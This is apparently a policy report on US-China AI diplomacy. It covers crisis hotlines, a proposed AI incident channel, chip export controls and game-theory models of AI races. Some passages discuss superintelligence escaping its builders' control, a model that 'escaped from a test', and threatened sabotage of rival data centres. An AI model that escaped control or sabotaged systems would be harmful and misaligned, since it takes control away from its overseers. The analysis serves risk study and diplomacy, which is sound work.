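Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. It used teleprinters instead of telephones so that leaders would have a written text and time to think. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going only to investigate. Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went, and neither government wanted to be drawn into the war.

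Beijing and Washington agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1998. It did little good on 1 April 2001, when a US Navy surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take their calls, probably because none wanted to speak before the leadership had settled on a position. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, and the two governments never agreed on which pilot had caused the collision.

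In 2015 the leaders of the US and China announced a cyber hotline along with a pledge against commercial cyber theft. Either side could use the hotline to escalate a dispute if it thought the other was not responding properly to a request for help with cybercrime. Officials had to work out its scope and procedures after the announcement, and the dialogue around it gradually ended during Trump's first term. The AI channel could end the same way, since it is part of a dialogue whose November round neither government has confirmed.

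On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Both sides had the equipment and staff for a call, but China refused it as a protest.

The day before, China had itself sent the kind of message that an AI channel would carry. It expressed regret and said that the balloon was a civilian research airship that the wind had blown off course. Washington called it a spy balloon. American officials later accepted that the wind might have changed its route, so part of the Chinese explanation may have been true. But the explanation did not help, because Washington was sure that the balloon was not civilian. An American message about the hospital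 would fail in the same way if it described the agent's developer as purely commercial and Beijing knew that the company also worked for the Pentagon.

### What better procedures would fix

Better procedures would have helped most in 2001. A duty officer with permission to acknowledge a message, without admitting fault, could have answered in minutes while the leaders worked out what to say. Regular use would also keep the AI channel from decaying the way the cyber hotline did. Operators in Washington and Moscow have traditionally exchanged test messages every hour to catch faults before a crisis.

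A written system might even have helped a little in 2023, because a notification still reaches the duty office when a minister refuses a phone call, and somebody there will probably read it. But no procedure can make the other government reply or believe the message.

A well-run office also cannot send facts that the company has not found. After the attack on Hugging Face, even a perfectly staffed centre in Washington would have had nothing definite to report for a week. During such a gap, the safest course would be for American officials to tell Beijing that they do not know the source, are asking the companies, and will write again at a stated hour. This would not be very reassuring, but unlike a denial, it would still be true if the agent turned out to be American.

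## What limits government talks

Officials could write the procedures for an incident channel in a few weeks if both governments wanted them. The obstacles predate the channel and also affect the rest of the agenda. Each government doubts the other's reasons for talking, and both lack some expertise and face pressure at home. They also openly disagree about advanced chips, a subject Washington tries to keep out of the AI talks.

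### What each side suspects

Sceptics in Washington argue that Beijing gains from the talks whether or not they make anyone safer. In their view, a Chinese delegation learns what American officials worry about and how much they know. They also argue that Xi gains status as the leader of one of two AI superpowers, and that Chinese officials can use every meeting to ask for looser chip controls. Kimmel adds the hawks' argument that long negotiations prolong a status quo that suits China in some areas.

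Before the May 2026 summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Beijing's AI priorities come mainly from fear of falling further behind the United States, and much less from worry about non-state actors using dangerous models (Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, 2026). If he is right, Chinese negotiators will hear American concerns about terrorists but bring the discussion back to chips.

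The best evidence for this is the 2024 Geneva meeting. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. That is an American interpretation of Chinese motives, and China's delegation also included its science and industry ministries. A government can also object to chip export controls at a meeting on AI risk and still be afraid of losing control of AI.

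The United States also hopes to learn from the talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

Many in Beijing think that Washington uses safety as a pretext for containing China. In the strongest version of this argument, the United States restricts chips to stay ahead, justifies the restrictions as security, and then proposes safety talks that would give it a say in what China may build. Kimmel mentions an op-ed in Chinese state media that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. According to Concordia AI's summary of her views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments and compliance rules defined by the United States alone. She also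 warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

American officials have supplied some of the evidence for this view. In June 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the US technological edge, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Proposals from people who care mainly about safety can raise the same suspicion in Beijing. One of them, Plan A, would have both countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel thinks China may regard such a deal as covert containment, which is understandable, since a pause would leave the United States ahead.

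#### The cyber pledge of 2015

Both sides can cite an earlier promise to support their suspicions. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes. Before the visit, the Obama administration had been considering sanctions over Chinese hacking, but it then did not impose them.

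Whether China kept the pledge is disputed. FireEye, an American security company, counted far fewer intrusions by China-based groups in 2016 than in 2013. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had just indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and Xi was tightening his control over the armed forces. The hackers may also have become better at hiding. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the pledge, and the Justice Department charged two men it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

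Hawks in Washington can conclude that Xi avoided sanctions by making a promise he did not intend to keep. Sceptics in Beijing can argue that the United States banned only the kind of spying it claimed not to do, and then made itself the judge. Leaked documents had shown in 2014 that the US National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, a Chinese company. The argument remains unsettled because nobody knows how much hacking there would have been without the pledge.

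Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Investigators can sometimes establish who took a file but can rarely prove why. An AI agreement would have the same flaw if it depended on whether a country had intended its agent to break into a foreign network.

The two governments have met despite their suspicion of each other. Suspicion matters most when a promise would require one side to disclose something or give something up. It is probably the biggest obstacle to such promises, because better staffing or a friendlier Congress would not remove it.

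### Who may speak, and what they know

The gap between expertise and authority that Xiao describes affects the official talks too. Kimmel writes that Washington and Beijing are both just beginning to form positions and recruit experts who can work with their own laboratories. A Treasury official who wants to discuss how a model escaped from a test has to get the explanation from its developer, who may not want it repeated to Chinese officials. Each delegation also needs people who can answer the other's questions, and in Geneva neither side had brought them.

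Kimmel suggests that Washington could easily bring in more expertise by asking for public comments on AI, as it did for the new Board of Trade after the May summit. Companies and researchers would say which safety efforts are less likely to succeed if the other country takes no part. Their answers would help American officials choose an agenda, but the officials would still need someone in the talks who could judge what the Chinese side said about it.

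Secrecy is harder to deal with, and it affects more than incident reports. When former US officials recommend the talks as a way to learn about Chinese vulnerabilities, they may persuade sceptics in Washington, but they also give Beijing a reason to send people who know little. The scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is likely to make American companies more cautious too. Its chief executive resigned in November 2026 over relationships that included one with a businesswoman whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. Few company lawyers will now encourage informal technical conversations with Chinese counterparts.

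Changes of president in Washington also limit the talks, because they give Chinese officials good reason to ask how long any American commitment will last. Xi has been in power since 2012 and has dealt with three American presidents, one of them in two separate terms. The cyber dialogue and the Geneva talks both lapsed when presidents changed. Formal rules may not last either. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Trump's officials never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

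Governments could fix much of the institutional problem by appointing permanent technical staff, so it limits talks less than mutual suspicion does. The lack of expertise seems to limit what an agreement can contain more than the chance of reaching one, as the unfinished incident channel suggests.

### Politics at home

#### Congress after the midterms

A president does not need permission from Congress to talk to Xi. But Congress can put chip controls into law, demand documents and make any concession politically damaging. Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026 and take control of Congress in January.

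The change is unlikely to soften chip policy, because both parties want strict controls. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to keep foreign adversaries from using American technology through cloud services. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were strongly signalling that they would push the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on high-end chips. He thought Beijing could sense trouble coming. Lawmakers were also close to a deal to ban Chinese cars.

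Some Democrats want to restrain AI itself. In a social media post in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If many of her colleagues agreed, Congress might support a safety agreement with China more readily than a trade deal, but one representative's post is little evidence that they will.

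The elections also affect what Trump wants from Beijing. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that a deal could help Trump after his party's losses in agricultural states.

#### Treasury against Commerce

Days before the Shenzhen summit, members of Trump's cabinet were arguing in public about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that gives Chinese firms access to Nvidia chips. The company reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of them, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export laws. The company has said there is no evidence that it illegally shipped advanced chips into China.

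On 13 November Bessent said on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export-control list. He said Commerce "has the pen" and would have to explain its delay. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) calls this an unusually public rebuke and says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

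Commerce issued the remote-access rule three days later and, in its announcement, credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, takes that wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Trump did not settle the argument. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, he told reporters that there were "two different views", one friendlier and one more willing to risk a confrontation, and that both were acceptable. Chinese negotiators therefore face a divided administration. The man who leads the AI dialogue for the United States pushed for the new chip rule, while a cabinet colleague had reportedly resisted such limits.

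According to The Straits Times, officials in Beijing believed these divisions had caused the latest restrictions, and so saw a reason to preserve the relationship with Trump himself. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University similarly blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". This explanation is hopeful for China, because a friendlier faction might later reverse a rule that came from infighting. But it probably understates support for the rule, since several departments and members of both parties had been asking for tighter controls.

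#### Taiwan and trade

China has several times interrupted useful dialogues over issues it considered more important. Kimmel recalls that Beijing suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi still agreed with Biden in November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China can evidently suspend work between officials while its leader keeps talking, but such a suspension could disable an incident channel, which depends on officials who answer at any hour.

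Trade also displaces AI talks, though less visibly. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board's agricultural group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November and that China's Commerce Ministry announced the results the next day. The AI round planned for the same week produced no announcement.

Domestic politics usually takes time and attention away from the AI talks, but during a crisis over Taiwan it could end them, just when each government would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. It is the constraint most likely to stop the talks outright, though its strength varies over time.

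### Chip export controls

US export controls require a licence to sell advanced chips and related technology to China, and forbid some sales altogether. The Commerce Department issued the central rules in October 2022, covering certain advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment. Its stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation.

The US Commerce Department tightened its 2022 chip export rules a year later. The 2022 rules had judged a chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold very powerful chips with slower connections to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the October 2023 rules replaced that test with performance density, which measures computing power relative to the size of the chip. They also extended licence requirements to more than 40 countries, to keep chips from reaching China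 through a third country. Sales to companies on a separate register, the Entity List, require licences for many more products.

American officials present these rules as matters of national security, but they have already suspended one after trade talks with China. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Two months later it suspended the new rule until November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The suspension gave Beijing reason to conclude that bargaining can loosen controls. It also explains why American hawks would be uneasy about an AI dialogue held within the trade talks.

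#### The H200 licences

Early in 2026 the Trump administration partly reopened chip sales to China. It began to review licence applications for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Buyers had to meet conditions, and there had to be enough supply in the United States.

By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked for. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

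The approvals did not guarantee sales, however. Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government had itself restricted some H200 sales, The Korea Times reports. Bessent told CNBC in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, according to TechRadar. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

This weakens the case for Washington easing chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. Carnegie rejects such a deal outright. Beijing might also offer little in return for chips that it discourages its own companies from buying. But its anger at the remote-access rule suggests that it still wants its companies to be able to use Nvidia's best chips, at least until Chinese ones are good enough.

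Americans disagree about what selling chips to China would achieve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a total ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks sales would help China's chip industry. Both men have a commercial interest, since Huang sells chips and Amodei competes with Chinese developers who want them. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip even after Washington had allowed them, which suggests that access to American chips does not by itself make China give up on making its own.

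#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips rented time on them in data centres outside China, and countries such as Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips. The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop such rentals.

The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA, or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between them.

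National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also cover chips already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia later takes on a large Chinese customer, its operator must ask Washington for permission. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of smuggling. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

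The Commerce Department now says that some of this renting was never legal. Its October 2023 rule forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and the department says this covered chips whose computing power such an entity would rent. But WilmerHale notes that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) says the claim may surprise many companies. Anyone in Beijing who already thinks Washington redefines security whenever it suits will see the claim as proof.

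#### The Nvidia affair

Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him. On 1 December he spent nearly 12 hours answering questions from House committee leaders, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He said he did not believe the woman was a spy and that the relationship had not compromised national security. But the committee's senior Democrat reported that Huang acknowledged some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, which he had previously denied.

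Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said the controversy had driven the remote-access rule. The timing supports him, since the rule appeared four days after the resignation. But the idea was older. The House had already passed a bill on remote access in January, and Bessent said his deputy had been pressing for action against Megaspeed for months. The controversy probably decided when the rule came out and which side won the argument within the administration.

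The affair is likely to outlast the rule's first months. Lutnick has agreed to testify before a Senate committee on 10 December, and Democrats plan more hearings once they control Congress. Any official who proposed giving China better chips in return for a safety promise would have to defend the offer at these hearings. Bessent has said he wants no further restrictions on older chips, but that would not loosen the existing ones.

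#### Beijing's threat

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman as saying that the rule departs from the consensus between the two presidents. He threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", but also asked for consultation. Because the threat was conditional, Xi could receive Trump warmly two days later without withdrawing it.

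Beijing has effective ways to retaliate. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics, to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire later that month. But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that new controls on rare earths would destroy the trade truce. China therefore has reason to save its strongest measures. Canceling the AI dialogue would do China much less harm, since no Chinese exporter would lose a sale.

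### Do controls prevent safety talks?

The claim that chip controls prevent AI talks is false if taken literally, because the governments have held every round while controls were in force. Biden and Xi agreed to talk in November 2023, a month after Washington tightened the rules. The Geneva meeting, the nuclear statement and the exchange of September 2026 all followed. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, yet Bessent reported an understanding on military AI when he returned home. That week the two militaries also held their annual talks on safety at sea, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

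Export controls on chips may still make talks less productive, as the argument over chips in Geneva suggests. Before the Shenzhen summit, the Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the chip dispute might affect the AI dialogue. Beijing may have postponed the round planned for 27 November as a protest, but there is no public evidence that it did.

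The order of events in 2025 and 2026 gives the weaker claim some support. Washington suspended the ownership rule in November 2025 and opened the way for H200 sales early in 2026, and in May the two presidents agreed to restart the talks. Looser controls may have helped, but so may the trade truce and a new generation of models that were better at hacking. Talks can take place under controls, but because every official round so far has done so, there is no way to tell how much more the talks would have achieved without controls.

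### Does an American lead make talks possible?

Supporters of the controls argue almost the opposite, that the United States can hold talks because it is ahead and that the controls protect this lead. Bessent made this link in May, and Kyle Chan's remark about Trump's leeway fits it. A president who believes he is winning can present a dialogue as sensible management, with less risk of seeming to ask for mercy.

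But Trump's officials also thought they were ahead in 2025, when there were no talks, so the American lead cannot explain why talks resumed. The new models are a better explanation. According to Geopolitechs, in the interview where he announced the talks, Bessent described Anthropic's Mythos model as a sudden jump in capability. The essay that Concordia AI summarised in May, from a prominent Chinese state think tank, also cited Mythos as an example of the growing risks.

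The country that is behind may also be less willing to accept limits than the leader, because they could keep it behind. Kimmel argues that China appears to be racing for parity in nuclear weapons instead of negotiating limits from behind, and considers this the stronger parallel to AI. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. But in 1963, when the American arsenal was still much larger, the Soviets agreed to the hotline, which did not limit either side's weapons.

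The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy argues that a narrower gap would increase the pressure to talk, because neither country could let the other turn frontier models into weapons without some shared understanding of red lines. That is plausible for talks about crises, but a narrower gap might not lead either country to accept limits on development, since both might think one more effort would win the race. The evidence supports only the modest claim that a US lead makes talks easier to defend in Washington. Such a lead may also make serious limits harder for Beijing to accept.

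### How much more the relationship can bear

McGuire thinks the September 2026 results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel that VOA reported on, he gave competition as the reason, saying that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still says dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. In May he recommended combining targeted talks with maximum pressure on China, which would itself keep the relationship tense.

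The September agreement left much unfinished. The US and China agreed to set up an incident channel, and they can define an incident and name someone to answer messages without trusting each other much more than they did then. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested starting with how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings also did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could provide a basis for later ones. Nothing they propose would require either country to slow its AI development.

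McGuire's estimate may also be out of date. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported in November went beyond the September texts, if both presidents meant it. How much cooperation the relationship allows has also changed before. In 2025 the two governments were not holding AI talks, and within a year Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue. R. David Edelman told Brookings (2026) that if anything unites the two countries, it is anxiety about what AI could do to their security. More incidents like the one at Hugging Face would add to that anxiety. Fudan University calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising but does not say what would overcome the dispute over chips.

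McGuire is probably right to be pessimistic about limits on training or weapons, which would require each side to give up an advantage and believe that the other had done the same. He seems too pessimistic about exchanges of information, which require smaller concessions and which both governments say they want. A written version of the military understanding or a published result from a second round would be evidence against his view. If the AI dialogue still has not met when the trade truce expires on 10 January, the talks may achieve even less than he expects.

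## How uncertainty about a rival changes behaviour: the formal models

Many people argue that both governments will keep speeding up unless each believes the other has slowed down. Because Washington does not know how far Chinese developers have got, and Beijing does not know what American laboratories are holding back, each prepares for the worst. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test whether this argument is consistent and identify its assumptions, but it cannot show that the two governments reason this way. Some models support the argument, while in others, governments that know more take greater risks.

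### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and it responds in kind. Both may end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. The best-known analysis is by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* argues that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

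AI does badly on the second test. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, and a new data centre looks much the same from a satellite whether its owner plans to design drugs or cyberweapons. Eric Drexler's newsletter essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Nobody knows yet whether AI will favour attack or defence overall.

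A small game shows how this can lead to a race that neither side wants. The United States and China each choose once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and show how much the United States values each outcome. China's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4 | 0 |
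| **US races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the US estimate of the chance that China races. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, which simplifies to 3 − p. Holding back is better only if p is below 1/3. An administration that puts the chance at 40% will race, because racing is worth 2.6 and holding back 2.4. If good evidence lowered its estimate to 20%, it would hold back, because holding back would then be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8.

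In this model, uncertainty causes the race. Both governments like mutual restraint best, but each will race if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to race. Because China makes the same calculation about the United States, American officials have to consider both what China wants and what it expects them to do.

### One changed number

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5 − 3p, which exceeds the value of holding back by 1 + p. The United States would then do better to race even if it were certain that China had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had held back. Reassurance cannot help, since neither side is racing out of fear alone. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever broke it.

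The change from 3 to 5 reflects a disagreement about whether it is better to be the only country with the most advanced AI or for neither country to rush towards it. People who would choose 5 expect the winner to control its system and gain a large, lasting and usable lead. People who would choose 3 think that the racer might lose control of the system or provoke an attack, or that the lead would soon disappear. Better intelligence about China would not settle this, because the disagreement is about the technology and the value of dominance.

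The forum post *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the common argument "if we don't build it, they will" assumes the second game. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that game's payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think advocates of racing may overestimate the value of winning, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

The two governments may also disagree about which game they are in. If Washington values winning at 3 and Beijing values it at 5, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race as well. A government that wants restraint therefore has to find out how much the other values winning, and the other has an obvious reason to understate it.

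### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the first game is the right one for superintelligence. They start from two assumptions made by those who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and care most about survival. They argue that, if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

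A system that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would give that rival a reason to attack the project before it was finished. The rival might see a limited strike on data centres or chip factories as less risky than being permanently dominated. A system strong enough to defeat the world's armies would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and a race leaves less time to learn how to keep control. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could dominate every other American institution, and the democracy that the race was meant to protect might not survive.

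Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, on the reading that fits their text, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below 8/9, or about 89%. This is why they think verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect. But the threshold is this high because the payoff for mutual restraint is 10, a number they chose only as an illustration.

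In another example, the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for waiting, so a government that cares only about survival builds. It would wait if it could be confident that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%. The example assumes that completing an American system would remove the Chinese threat entirely.

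The argument applies less well to Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party would lose nothing if liberal democracy ended, although its leaders might well fear whoever controlled such a system. The argument also hardly applies to governments that want a general technological lead and do not expect a decisive weapon. Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 that this view was still dominant in American politics.

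### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of a pre-emptive attack could deter states from bidding for AI dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state considering such a bid would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly at first and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres.

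In the second game, the threat of sabotage reduces the value of racing alone. Suppose sabotage would leave the racer with nothing. If the rival has a 40% chance of detecting the project in time and destroying it, the expected value of racing alone falls from 5 to 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the first game. Any chance above 20% would make holding back the better reply to a rival who holds back. The threat might therefore deter even a government that has no moral objection to racing and no fear of accidents.

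But this works only if the rival can see the project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites two critiques from 2025. David Abecassis of MIRI asks what would have to change for the plan to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Michael Mazarr examines whether the competition could be stable.

One condition is a line that both sides recognise. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance might consist of the same training runs a company would do for its next commercial product. If the line is vague, a cautious state may cross it without knowing. The attacker also has to strike early enough to matter, and may find that the developer has copied the model to another site.

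Timing also weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state that is unsure whether it has suffered a nuclear attack can wait before retaliating, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so uncertainty is a reason to strike sooner. A false alarm could start the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent, especially during a confrontation over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says an AI race would make such a confrontation more likely to end in war.

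Katzke and Futerman rely on the same fear of conflict, but they want states to agree not to build superintelligence and to check each other's compliance. They think fear of war might be enough to enforce the agreement. Their proposal needs less sabotage and more inspection, but it depends on both governments believing that superintelligence would be decisive.

### Racing to the Precipice

These arguments all concern a rival's intentions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, instead examines what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are. It concludes that this knowledge can increase the danger, contrary to the usual view that uncertainty does.

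In the simplest version, two teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher c − s wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the loser took.

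A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, e, is the value a team loses if its rival wins safely, which leaves it with 1 − e. When e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster. The other parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. The results are easiest to derive when μ and e are both 1.

#### Nobody knows any capability

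If teams don't know even their own capability, they have no reason to behave differently from each other, so both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε, and each extra win is worth s, so it gains εs. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its system is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

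#### Each team knows its own capability

Suppose the rival sets its safety at half its capability, so its score is also half its capability. A team that aims for a score of k beats any rival whose capability is below 2k, which happens with probability 2k. It has c − k left for safety, so its expected payoff is 2k(c − k). This is highest when k = c/2, so s = c/2 is the best reply to a rival who follows the same rule.

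The more capable team always wins. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67%.

#### Everyone knows everything

When e = 1, the weaker team has nothing to lose, since a safe defeat is worth 0 to it. It would drop all its precautions if that let it win, so the leader must keep its score at least as high as the weaker team's full capability. The leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than its lead. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so the risk is again 67%.

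#### What the averages hide

All three results agree with the general formulas that Armstrong and colleagues give. Applied to other values, the same formulas produce these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge raises the danger in every row compared with complete ignorance. But under complete ignorance, developers don't know their own capability either, and in the first row, learning it accounts for the whole increase. Armstrong and colleagues argue that complete ignorance was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. It fits a government today less well if that government can test its own companies' models.

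The second and third columns matter more for the United States and China, and there public knowledge can be better or worse than private information. When capability counts for more (second row), public knowledge is worse. Under private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means both teams are weak, whereas under public information the teams only have to be close in capability. When enmity is lower (third row), public knowledge is better, because the weaker team would lose something in a disaster and is less willing to gamble.

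Even the tie in the first row hides large differences between individual races. A team with a capability of 0.9 that knows only its own strength chooses a safety level of 0.45. If it learns that its rival is at 0.1, it can raise this to 0.8, but if the rival is at 0.8, it has to cut it to 0.1. Revealing the gap can therefore make this race much safer or much more dangerous, depending on how large the gap is. Whether the United States and China would benefit from knowing more about each other may likewise depend on what they would find out.

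In most versions of the model, adding teams also makes things worse. This matters because the US and China each have several competing developers, and a two-player model leaves out the rivalry among them.

### Why the models disagree

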